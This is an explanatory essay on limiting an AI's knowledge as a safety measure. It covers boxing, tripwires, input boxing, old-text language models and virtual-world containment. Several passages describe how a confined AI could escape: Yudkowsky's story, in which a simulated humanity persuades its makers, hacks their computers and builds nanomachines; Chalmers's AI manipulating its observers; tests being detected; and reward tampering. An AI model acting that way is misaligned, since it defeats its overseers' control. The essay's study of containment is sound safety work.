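# Limiting what an advanced AI knows as a safety measure, and how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has treated the idea

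## What it means to limit an AI's knowledge

Knowledge limitation means restricting what an AI system can learn, know or represent in order to limit the harm it can do. It is one approach within AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious damage. Much of the research in that field aims to give systems good goals. Knowledge limitation is a precaution in case the goals turn out bad, or nobody can tell whether they are good. It is meant to leave the system without the information it would need to act on them.

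An AI with limited knowledge might, for example, be as able as a human but know only what people knew in the Middle Ages. It could reason, plan, lie and learn a trade, but it could not culture a virus or break into a bank's computers, because it would never have heard of viruses or computers. For the same reason, it could not design a vaccine or repair a power grid. Its ignorance would not last forever. Humans got from fourteenth-century to twenty-first-century knowledge in about seven hundred years, with much the same brains and nobody to tell them the answers. A faster mind, or one with a few modern clues, might need far less time. Most of the disagreement about knowledge limitation is about how quickly the AI would catch up and how useful it would be until then.

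The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, took an unusual position in that disagreement. Its writers doubted that limiting its knowledge could contain a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, but they proposed some such limits themselves.

### Learning and knowledge

The medieval example shows the difference between learning capacity, the general ability to learn, and domain knowledge, which is what a mind has learned about a particular subject. The word "intelligence" often conflates the two. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) cites infants as proof that a mind can have learning capacity without domain knowledge: a newborn has no vocabulary or grammar of any specific language, yet learns whichever language it hears.

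Drexler also singles out contingent knowledge, which could have been otherwise and which a mind cannot get by thinking alone. It includes the vocabulary of Chinese, most of biology, and the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. A good enough thinker could rebuild mathematics and logic without outside information. A restriction on contingent facts is therefore more likely to hold, provided that nothing else the system sees gives them away. Drexler concedes that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge about the world.

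Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which make this separation concrete. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input (a sentence, say) into an output (the next word). Training usually begins with random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. The weights come to encode facts because facts help with prediction, without anyone writing them in. The facts end up spread across many weights, with no index showing where each one is stored. The learning procedure is compact, as Drexler observes, and most of the finished system comes from the data.

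A developer can in principle keep a network ignorant of a subject by changing only its training data and leaving the learning procedure alone. But developers train large language models on much of the public internet, so the models have broad knowledge of almost everything people have written down, and keeping them ignorant of any subject takes deliberate work.

### Where a developer can restrict knowledge

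Developers can start limiting an AI's knowledge before training, by removing documents on a chosen subject from the training data. This method is called data filtering. The AI then learns about that subject only what the remaining documents imply.

Developers can also control the environment in which a system learns and the inputs it receives once it is in use. They can train it in a simulated world that makes up its entire experience. They can cut it off from the internet and give it one narrow question at a time. Or they can restart it from the same saved state for every task, an option Drexler describes, so that it does not accumulate information from one task to the next.

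After training, a model's knowledge is stored in its weights, so removing knowledge means changing the weights. This is called unlearning. No index shows which weights hold which fact, so the developer has to either find the relevant weights first or train the network further until it stops showing the knowledge.

The last place to limit an AI's knowledge is in its reasoning. The system may receive evidence about a chosen part of reality and be capable of learning from it, but its design prevents it from modeling that part or allows only a crude model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, called this epistemic exclusion.

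Restricting one source of an AI's knowledge does little to restrict the others. A language model whose training data contained no virology can still learn some from a textbook chapter that a user pastes into the conversation, and a web search tool can quickly supply what was filtered out. Cutting off internet access does not remove knowledge already in the model's weights.

### What a developer can withhold

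The most obvious knowledge to withhold is dangerous skills, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, build a nerve agent, or break into a computer network. A system that lacks these skills cannot use them, either on its own or to help a person commit a crime.

A human model is an AI system's internal representation of how people think and behave. A system with a poor human model has trouble predicting what its overseers will believe, and so has trouble deceiving them. A system that didn't know about the wider world, including the internet and other computers it could copy itself to, would find it harder to think of escaping.

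Developers may also want to withhold facts about the system's own situation: that it is a computer program, who made it, and above all whether it is in a test or in real use. Withholding these facts takes away none of the system's skills, and it makes test results more reliable, because a system that cannot tell a test from real use cannot choose to behave well only in the test. The ability to tell the difference is called evaluation awareness.

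Some limits on an AI's knowledge are much more disruptive than others. Leaving out virology mainly makes the AI less useful to virologists, while leaving out human psychology would cripple nearly every product that people talk to. Hiding the fact that the AI is being tested doesn't affect users, but it requires testers to build tests that look like real life.

### Bostrom's scheme of capability control

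In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the methods for controlling a superintelligence into motivation selection, which shapes what an AI wants, and capability control, which limits what it can do. According to John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom holds that developers must apply either kind before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be able to overcome any constraint. Bostrom describes four types of capability control.

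Boxing, or containment, restricts the channels through which the AI and the outside world can affect each other. Physical boxing means giving the AI no robot arms and perhaps enclosing it in a metal cage to block radio signals, which a computer can produce by moving electrons around in its own circuits. Informational boxing limits communication, in the extreme case to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. Bostrom mainly worries that a clever machine might manipulate the people who communicate with it.

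Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it gains by cooperating. In one of Bostrom's versions, the AI's only goal is to obtain secret strings of numbers, which its makers hand over one by one. The first string gives it 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the next gives 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. The AI therefore has little reason to risk missing the next string by attempting a long plot to seize the whole supply.

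Stunting limits the AI's faculties or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or supplying it with data from only one field. Tripwires are checks that shut the project down if the AI tries to breach its confinement, if its abilities grow suspiciously fast, or if monitors find a suspicious change in its internal workings.

Limiting an AI's knowledge fits most naturally under stunting, a method Bostrom has reservations about. Too much stunting leaves an ordinary dumb program, while too little leaves a machine that can overcome its handicaps. Danaher reports Bostrom's view of informational stunting using the example of an AI that may process only facts about peptide chemistry. Even that dataset could fail to confine the AI. The facts might reveal something about the circumstances in which people gathered them, or bear on other fields in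 ways the developers do not foresee. The AI might also work out a great deal by reasoning alone, with hardly any data.

Bostrom's other methods also depend partly on the AI's ignorance. Informational boxing restricts what information reaches the AI as well as what gets out. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, tripwires work best when the AI does not know it is being tested. Anthropic capture, one of the incentive methods, relies on an AI that cannot rule out that it lives in a simulation and therefore behaves as the simulators would want. An AI that knew everything about its own situation would defeat both tripwires and anthropic capture.

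The host of the reading group objected more generally that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a careful project relying on them may lose to a careless one. The host added that this could be too gloomy, because a restricted AI might still be useful enough to help create a more stable situation.

In the comments beneath the post, a reader illustrated informational stunting with a blacklist of subjects: weapons, explosives, genetics, chip design, programming languages and more. The reader thought an AI with these gaps would make a good household robot and would need several weeks to learn to hack if it got onto the internet. Another reader doubted that anyone could enforce the ban on programming languages, arguing that the ability to understand structure is probably part of general intelligence and that an AI without access to its own code might still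 build a stronger intelligence in its memory. Both comments are amateur speculation, but they suggest that a blacklist would be hard to enforce and might delay a dangerous AI by only a few weeks.

Knowledge limitation differs from three similar safety measures. Limits on output stop a system from passing on what it knows, as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a user who persuades the chatbot to answer, or an engineer who removes the refusals, can still get at it. Limits on computing power make a system slower or smaller without controlling what it doesn't know. Bostrom's term "stunting" covers slow hardware too, so it is broader than knowledge limitation. Secrecy among researchers keeps knowledge from people, but a laboratory may decline to publish a dangerous result that its own AI knows. Secrecy matters to knowledge limitation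 mainly because published results often end up in training data.

### How much a learner can infer

Whether any of this can hold depends on how far a capable learner gets from the evidence it is allowed. Probability theory gives the standard account of learning from evidence, Bayesian updating. A reasoner assigns each hypothesis h a probability P(h) before it sees the data d, and afterwards revises it by the rule

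P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d),

where P(d | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is the probability of the data overall. Suppose that a system gives odds of one to nine that it is in a test. It then notices something, perhaps a suspiciously tidy set of files, that is five times as likely in a test as in real use. The odds become five to nine, and the probability rises from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. Nobody told the system anything about tests. Withheld facts can seep back in this way through many small clues.

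Bayesian updating needs a list of hypotheses and their starting probabilities. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, supplies both. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be generating the data. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs, which represent simpler explanations, count for more. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the rest make the predictions. No real computer can carry this out, because no general procedure can determine what every possible program will eventually do. Solomonoff induction instead serves as an ideal to compare actual learners against.

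AIXI, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, extends the ideal from prediction to action. Nate Soares describes a bounded version in *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay for MIRI. The program treats every possible machine up to some level of complexity as a hypothesis about its surroundings. It discards the hypotheses that do not fit its observations, weights the rest by simplicity, and takes the actions they predict will earn the highest score. It does not examine the inner workings of the hypotheses or take into account how the score is produced. Soares warns that if the program can tamper with the device that awards the score, it will very probably plan to break the device open and rig the result.

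An agent like this starts with no domain knowledge and the greatest possible learning capacity, which makes it the hardest case for keeping an AI safe by limiting what it knows. Even so, it cannot recover a fact that has left no trace in its data. When two hypotheses predict everything it has seen equally well, it can choose between them only by their simplicity, and the history of the Chinese language cannot be deduced from simplicity. People in this debate disagree sharply about how closely real machines, with limited time and memory, will resemble this ideal.

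### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Soares, its executive director at the time, wrote in his essay that its mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. A later MIRI overview lists four claims behind its concern: people have a general intelligence that the AI systems of the day lacked; AI systems could become much more intelligent than people; such systems would probably have a dominant advantage over people; and they would not be beneficial by default.

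The institute chose its research problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the task were far easier, for instance with unlimited computing power. Idealised learners such as AIXI are useful for answering that question. Soares is clear that nobody intends to run them. They show which concepts are still missing, much as the theory of perfect chess preceded practical chess programs. But the habit of reasoning from an ideal learner inclines people to think about what a mind without practical limits could infer, which makes it seem hard to keep an AI ignorant.

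MIRI's views on limiting an AI's knowledge are spread across texts that don't all speak for the institute to the same degree. Technical papers and research agendas carry the institute's name. Essays by Soares, Yudkowsky and other staff, many of them on the discussion site LessWrong, give the writers' own opinions, which colleagues did not always share. Some of the material is conversation. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky answers under his own name but the other participants are anonymous, so their remarks can't be taken as MIRI's position. Work by associates is harder to classify. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, look for a way to keep a powerful AI from changing the world very much, and the title page lists Stuart Armstrong under both the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Outside commenters also wrote at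 great length beneath MIRI's posts, often to disagree, and made some of the most determined arguments for controlling what an AI knows.

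## Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a little data reveals a great deal

Limiting an AI's knowledge protects people only if an AI with little data stays ignorant of most things. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against that assumption in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. Dozens of later LessWrong posts link to it. The story gives his own view, not MIRI's.

### The flickering stars

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the talent of an Einstein. Starting one night, about once a second, a star somewhere in the galaxy becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes appear in a regular rhythm only from Earth. Astronomers treat each brightening as one binary digit and each dimming as the other, so they receive a message at one bit per second.

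The bits fall into groups of 32, each made of four 8-bit numbers, and neighbouring groups are nearly the same. After 16,384 bits, or a little under five hours, the message almost starts again, because the 513th group closely resembles the first. The groups therefore form rows of 512. They look like a picture, except that neighbours along a row are more alike than neighbours in a column, which an ordinary flat picture would not show. The flickering stops after 256 rows, about a month and a half in. The whole grid comes to

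32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits,

or half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photograph.

After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the known data, the scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

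Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits already fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid, ten years after that, shows how the movements speed up and slow down, so people have to make major revisions to their physics. From the fifth grid onwards, each looks almost exactly as expected. Humanity has worked out much of the physics of another universe from a few frames of what is effectively a video.

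After millennia of frames, people can make out creatures using tentacles to move objects and make signs. The creatures are trying to teach humanity the word "rock". They are slow and not very bright, and humanity concludes that its universe is a simulation running on one of their computers. Half a billion human years pass in three of the creatures' days, so the ten years between frames last about five thousandths of a second for them.

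Humanity guesses at the creatures' psychology, pretends to be stupid, and waits a million years for them to explain how to reply. It then needs about thirty of their minutes to learn more about them and talk them into granting internet access, and five more to learn their network protocols. It reads their physics papers, breaks into their computers, and sends instructions to laboratories that make their equivalent of proteins. Someone unaware of what is going on mixes the contents of some vials, and the mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build better ones, so humanity can now act in the outer world at a reasonable speed.

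The people in the story stand for a confined AI, and the creatures with tentacles stand for its makers. Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. A faster and better reasoner would learn much more from much less. In his boldest example, a superintelligence that learns by Bayesian updating watches a falling apple through a webcam. He claims that by the third frame it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. If a bent blade of grass were in view, the first frame might be enough. He reasons that the laws of physics are not very complicated, and that Bernhard Riemann invented the necessary geometry before Einstein had a use for it.

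### How much a message can reveal

People occasionally objected to Yudkowsky that a finite amount of data can reveal only a finite amount about the world. He agrees but says they wrongly assume the limit must be low. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is also finite but too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

Information theory makes the limit exact. It measures uncertainty in bits. If a question X has possible answers x with probabilities p(x), the uncertainty about it, called entropy, is

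H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Eight equally likely answers, for instance, make three bits of uncertainty. The information that a message M carries about X is the average amount by which reading M reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M).

This quantity can't exceed H(M), the uncertainty about the message itself. A message n bits long has at most n bits of uncertainty, so it carries at most n bits of information about anything. A repetitive message carries fewer, since a reader could have predicted part of it, and it can't carry more than its compressed version would. The grid in the story is highly repetitive, so its limit is well below 4,194,304 bits.

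A second way to put the limit concerns hypotheses. Suppose that the hypotheses predicting a 1 as the next bit have a total probability of p, and the rest predict a 0. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates the share 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates the share p. The share that the reader should expect to eliminate is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half, and then equals one half. A lucky bit can do better. If p is 1 per cent and a 1 arrives, it eliminates 99 per cent of the probability at a stroke, but that happens only once in a hundred times, and the expected share is just under 2 per cent.

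The last limit is relevance. If a piece of data is equally probable under every answer to a question, then by Bayes' rule it does not change the probabilities of the answers. Yudkowsky says that a reasoner learns nothing about a quantity from a bit that has zero correlation with it; strictly, the two must be statistically independent. But two pieces of data can each be useless alone and decisive together, as an encrypted message and its key are, so someone who censors an AI's data by checking facts one at a time could let both through.

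Finding one person among the eight billion alive illustrates these limits. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough in principle. A person's sex gives about one bit, their birthday about 8.5, and living in a particular town of 100,000 about 16.3. Their year of birth gives another 6.3, assuming eighty equally common years. That makes about 32 bits and leaves one or two candidates. The results of 33 coin tosses also contain 33 bits but rule nobody out, and a video of a falling rock contains millions of bits, hardly any of which help identify a particular person.

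Yudkowsky compares the scientists in his story with Solomonoff induction, the ideal learner that considers every computable hypothesis, and concludes that they come nowhere near it. He would like to say that no superintelligence will come remotely close either, but he does not trust himself to set limits on such a mind and says he would bet on that claim only at moderate odds.

The mathematics is sound, and it answers the crude objection that half a megabyte must be too little data to reveal much. It doesn't show how much any real machine would extract, or that a given half-megabyte is related to what the machine's makers want to hide.

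### What the people in the story already knew

The scientists in the story start with centuries of mathematics, physics, cryptography and biology, developed by people who lived in a rich world and could experiment on it. They draw on this knowledge to recognise a projection and to guess, from what they know of evolution, at the aliens' minds. An AI that had seen only three frames from a webcam would have none of this knowledge.

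Yudkowsky replies to part of this objection in the story. He argues that minds that had never seen a three-dimensional scene on a flat surface would still have invented vector spaces, and that minds that had never seen a billiard ball speed up would have invented calculus for other purposes. That is plausible for mathematics, but people learned evolutionary psychology from animals and fossils.

The escape also depends on information that the grids do not contain. Humanity works out the physics from the grids, but the aliens explain how to send a reply. It learns the network protocols after it gets onto the network, and much of the detailed science from the aliens' papers. Protocols are contingent knowledge in Drexler's sense, because somebody chose them and they could have been different. So even in Yudkowsky's story, humanity uses what it deduces to persuade the aliens to hand over the contingent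 facts it needs, rather than deducing those facts itself.

For anyone trying to limit what an AI knows, that makes the story a stronger warning about conversation than about webcams. If an AI can talk with people, its makers can't assume it knows only what they first gave it.

In 2022 a LessWrong member set readers a puzzle, *Contest: An Alien Message*, in which a friend at NASA sends a binary file with no explanation. The organiser allowed two weeks, but according to the *Alien message contest solution* the participants solved it in two days. The file was the output of a short program, a continuous variant of a tag system, which is a simple machine that repeatedly removes items from one end of a list and adds others according to fixed rules. The result supports Yudkowsky's view that regular data reveals the rule behind it. But the file stored its numbers in the floating-point format of ordinary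 computers, which the participants already knew and a true outsider would have had to work out. One commenter complained that the format should have been either disclosed or part of the puzzle.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined Yudkowsky's boldest example in detail in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal takes Yudkowsky to claim that a machine with no other information would think Newton's law of gravity probable after three frames of the apple, and would give general relativity a decent chance after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. titotal acknowledges a weaker reading, in which the machine merely invents the equations while playing with mathematics, but sets it aside because the important question is whether the machine can get usable knowledge from the frames.

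titotal grants that the first images would teach the machine a lot. A single image eliminates countless possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame allows a guess about acceleration. After that the returns fall off quickly, because the twenty-first frame contains almost nothing that the first twenty did not. Nor does a better camera necessarily help: with the lens cap on in a dark room, a 400-megapixel camera captures little more than a toy one.

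The main difficulty is that the frames seem to be evidence against Newton's law of gravitation. The law holds that all masses attract each other, yet two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel, without visibly moving toward each other. titotal calculates the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart at about two trillionths of a newton. The post then understates the resulting acceleration by a factor of about ten, but the error doesn't affect the argument. In ten seconds each apple would move roughly a billionth of a metre, far too little for a webcam to detect. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times the force. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the machine would have to suppose that an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple lies far outside the frame. It might more simply suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally,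 or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship.

General relativity is even harder to infer. Astronomers needed long, precise records of Mercury's orbit, and photographs of starlight during a solar eclipse, to see where its predictions differ from Newton's. titotal also tricked readers by using two computer-generated pictures in the post, one of an apple and one of grass, made with code that included neither theory of gravity.

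The replies on LessWrong focused on what counts as simple. One commenter pointed out that an observed inverse-square force fits Newton's theory and general relativity equally well, so a reasoner that weighs hypotheses by simplicity needs some reason to start with Newton. Einstein's field equations fit on one line for someone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces, and Newton's theory may look simpler only because people learn flat geometry first. titotal had argued that a programmer simulating an apple would choose Newton's theory or something cruder. The commenter answered that this confuses the theory that is easiest to compute with the one that is shortest to state. titotal eventually agreed that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but pointed out that a machine with three frames lacks that knowledge. The commenter declined to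 defend the three-frame claim.

Another reply proposed treating the machine as an approximation to AIXI, the idealised agent that tests every hypothesis against its data. This commenter argued that the basic laws of physics probably take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. Another participant cited Yudkowsky's estimate that the laws take about 500 bits. The best objection concerned what the thread called bridge rules, the part of a hypothesis that connects the laws of physics to the pixels. To predict a picture, the machine has to describe a camera, a planet and an apple as well as gravity, and those descriptions are far longer than the laws. A learner that minimises total length might therefore accept worse physics in exchange for a shorter account of the camera. The argument's defender thought that a megabyte or so might cover the bridge rules, but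 admitted that nobody in the thread had done the calculation. Nobody could point to a physically feasible machine that comes near to AIXI, either.

titotal wins on the stronger reading. Three webcam frames do not contain the evidence that separates general relativity from its rivals, and no amount of thought can put it there. On the weaker reading Yudkowsky may well be right, since a very fast mathematician could have Einstein's equations somewhere on its list. But a theory on a list of millions is of little use to a machine that wants to build something. titotal adds that a real advanced AI would have far more data than this, so the result should not reassure anyone very much.

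### Using the same limits to confine an AI

If data limits what a learner can know, a developer might be able to confine an AI by controlling its data. A proposal called input boxing tries to guarantee confinement this way. It restricts how many bits the AI receives, whereas most containment schemes restrict what an AI can do or say. It makes the worst-case assumption that the AI draws every valid conclusion from the information it has, so the developer can control only what information the AI starts with and what it receives later.

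The proposal relies on a theorem of the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about control systems, such as thermostats. To control something is to reduce the uncertainty about what state it ends up in. Let ΔH(blind) be the greatest reduction that a controller can achieve without measuring anything, and let I be the information it gains by measuring. The reduction it can achieve with measurement then satisfies

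ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I.

Each bit of observation allows at most one extra bit of control, however clever the controller is. Suppose that a dial's pointer is at one of eight equally likely positions, and that the controller can turn it by any number of steps. If the controller turns it without observing it, three bits of uncertainty about its position remain. If a sensor reports which half of the dial the pointer is in, the controller can turn it so that it always ends in the same half, and two bits remain.

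Input boxing applies this to an AI by keeping a running account of its information. If C is what the AI starts with, i the rate at which it takes in information and o the rate at which it uses information up, then at time T it has

I(T) = C + ∫₀ᵀ (i − o) dt.

Let I(X) be the information about the outside world needed for some action X, such as the easiest possible escape. The AI is boxed with respect to X as long as I(T) is smaller than I(X), a condition that does not include the AI's intelligence.

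A natural objection is that a few bits can have enormous effects. For example, a short password can unlock a long file, which may contain everything the AI needs. But the password helps only if the AI can then read the file, and a developer who limits all its information would block that too. This reply assumes that the developer can limit all of the AI's information, which is a lot to assume. Even a crude camera might pick up the vibration of nearby voices or changes in a magnetic field, and a perfect reasoner could use either. Developers also have to count what the AI knows at the start, which is a vast amount for a language model trained on the public internet.

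The theorem has another gap, in its term for blind action. If the controller of the dial has a reset button that sends the pointer to zero from any position, it can remove all three bits of uncertainty without a sensor. Similarly, an AI can erase a disk without knowing what is on it. The theorem limits how much observation adds to control, but some kinds of damage need very little observation. The idea that the AI "uses up" information is also doubtful where the world doesn't change, because a lock's combination is just as useful after the AI has opened the lock once.

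Nobody has calculated I(X) for any realistic escape, and without that number nobody can use the condition to certify a system as safe. If the number is small, an AI that meets the condition may know too little to be useful. Supporters of input boxing see this problem and suggest withholding only the information that bears on dangerous actions, or delaying everything the AI receives by a day so that it can't exploit fast-moving events such as stock prices. They accept that selective withholding gives up the guarantee. It is then ordinary knowledge limitation, and somebody has to judge which facts are dangerous and what the AI could infer from the rest.

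Yudkowsky and the supporters of input boxing rely on compatible mathematics. They disagree on the empirical questions of how many relevant bits a dangerous act requires and whether developers can keep an AI below that number.

### Language models that know only the past

Since 2025, researchers have been able to study a more limited version of this question by training language models only on text from before a certain date. Such a model has never read about later discoveries, so researchers can test whether it makes any of them on its own.

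A developer can't get the same effect by telling a modern model to pretend. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that leading models failed when asked to write convincingly as people of an earlier time. In up to a fifth of cases, depending on the model, they added disclaimers, such as saying they were unfamiliar with something as of 1914. The same study describes GPT-1914, a small model trained from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914. Only this kind of training guaranteed freedom from anachronism, and it remained unclear whether such models could ever reason as well as modern ones.

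Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known discovery test, which is to train a model on text up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) sets out a version in which the model receives only observations from before relativity, along with requirements of consistency. A model trained on text up to 1911 would have far more to go on than a webcam, because Riemann's geometry, special relativity and the odd behaviour of Mercury's orbit were all in print by then. If a model passed, it would show that a mind can soon recover a withheld discovery when the groundwork is in its data, but it would not add support for Yudkowsky's claim about three webcam frames.

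Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis attempted something similar. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion weights, on old text and then on physics texts. Hla then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to make it reason about experiments that contradict nineteenth-century physics. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model receives evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and has to explain why the old physics fails. That version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and Hla describes it as an early milestone that a later version surpassed. A companion model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its knowledge includes Max Planck's early work but not special relativity.

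These scores are weak evidence that the model can make discoveries. People who know the answers chose the experiments, and choosing the right anomaly to investigate is a large part of making a discovery. The experiments also point mostly to quantum physics, so they do not test for general relativity. The 0.58 version was built on a base model trained on 22 billion tokens, and Hla discloses in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model of that size had seen some text from after 1900. He trained a cleaner one for comparison.

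Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether it can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines, but the experiment they report tests programming. They showed models with no knowledge of digital computers a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing a hundred attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than otherwise identical models trained on the web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

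That is a small but real inference about a subject absent from the model's training. It also shows how quickly a model can begin to fill a gap in its training once someone gives it a few examples. Whether models can reconstruct facts that developers have deliberately removed is a separate question, which bears on data filtering.

The poor results offer little reassurance about a superintelligence. talkie was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than it would take to write down the laws of physics, but like other neural networks of its size, it uses that information inefficiently. A more capable learner might do much better with the same books. Poor transcriptions also explain part of talkie's weakness. In controlled tests, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

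Stronger modern systems also seem to depend on having seen the relevant material. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research problems from 30 scientific papers, and all but one of the models did worse on papers published after their training data ended. The later papers may have been harder, and a publication date is only a rough guide to whether a paper's content was in a model's training data.

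The historical models also show how difficult it is to keep knowledge out. Levine and his co-authors filtered their collection for anachronisms, yet an earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The larger version had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, and through wrong dates in library records. The newer software used to transcribe the pages also sometimes inserted modern facts. The developers used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers during its later training, and they accept that this had an anachronistic influence on its behaviour.

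It is even harder to confirm from the outside that a model is ignorant. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text is meant to end in 1840. Such a model cannot report its own cutoff, so the researchers gave it year-by-year histories compiled after 1840 and measured how surprising it found each year. They expected surprise to rise after 1840, and it did. But surprise also rose by 9 to 20 per cent in other models of older Chinese text, including some whose training data did not stop in 1840.

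## Raising AI systems in a simulated world without modern knowledge

Even a model trained only on old books learns a good deal about the real world. Developers who raised an AI inside a simulated world could instead choose everything it saw. The AI might grow up in a valley of farmers and know nothing of computers, laboratories or its developers. The developers could watch how it treated its neighbours before trusting it with anything in the real world.

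### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers presented a version of this idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit and published it in *The Singularity* (2010). He was writing about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Even if designers had tried to make a superhuman system benign, they would want to check it before giving it access to the world. During that check, a system with a robot body could compete with people for space and energy, or hurt them. Chalmers therefore suggested building the first systems in virtual worlds, where they could act freely without acting on our world.

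He called the ideal version a leakproof singularity, a virtual environment whose laws ensure that nothing done inside it can let anything out. He contrasted it with the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill releases people from a simulated world. Inside the leakproof environment, each generation of AI systems could improve on the last while people watched and decided whether to release the results.

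Chalmers then explains why a perfect seal would be pointless. An AI that has no effect on people is no use to them, and even observing it lets information out. The observers can also release it by connecting it to the internet or giving it a body, and many of its benefits depend on their doing so. The AI could therefore escape by making the observers want to release it, without finding a flaw in the software. If it could talk to them, it might offer to cure diseases or end poverty. An AI++ that never talked to anyone but had read human texts could still persuade its observers, because it could work out their psychology and behave accordingly.

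For this reason Chalmers wanted to stop information from leaking in as well as out. The makers should not communicate with the AI or give it facts about themselves, and they should leave as few quirks of design as possible. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of his talk, lists "no external input" as one of his rules. In the paper he changed this to "minimize input" and conceded that people cannot design a world without leaving some evidence of themselves in it. An AI++ might find hints that its makers had missed, or even plan an escape just because somebody might have designed its world.

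Chalmers concluded that if a superintelligence in a virtual world "wants to escape, it almost certainly will." He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, because he expected that people could observe these systems without giving up control, at least at first. If the systems turned out well, their makers could lower the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the systems physical bodies and access to their own code.

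He also suggested running the minds separately from the physics of their world, as video games do. Inhabitants who examined their bodies would not find the machinery that does their thinking, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are different substances. They would also find it hard to make themselves more intelligent.

### Cannell's 2010 proposal

Also in 2010, Jacob Cannell, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* that whole communities of AI systems be raised to believe they are human. He argued that this belief would be rational, since nothing in their experience would count against it, and that they would not try to escape because they would not know they were confined. He assumed that the AI systems would be loosely modelled on the human brain, and that there would be many of them because signals take too long to cross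 a single giant mind. Their operators could pause or rewind the simulated world and listen to any inhabitant's inner monologue.

In Cannell's default world, the operators erase every flaw they can find and never show themselves. In another, they pose as a god, perform miracles, and promise heaven to inhabitants who dedicate themselves to their work. He thought science fiction or fantasy worlds could also work.

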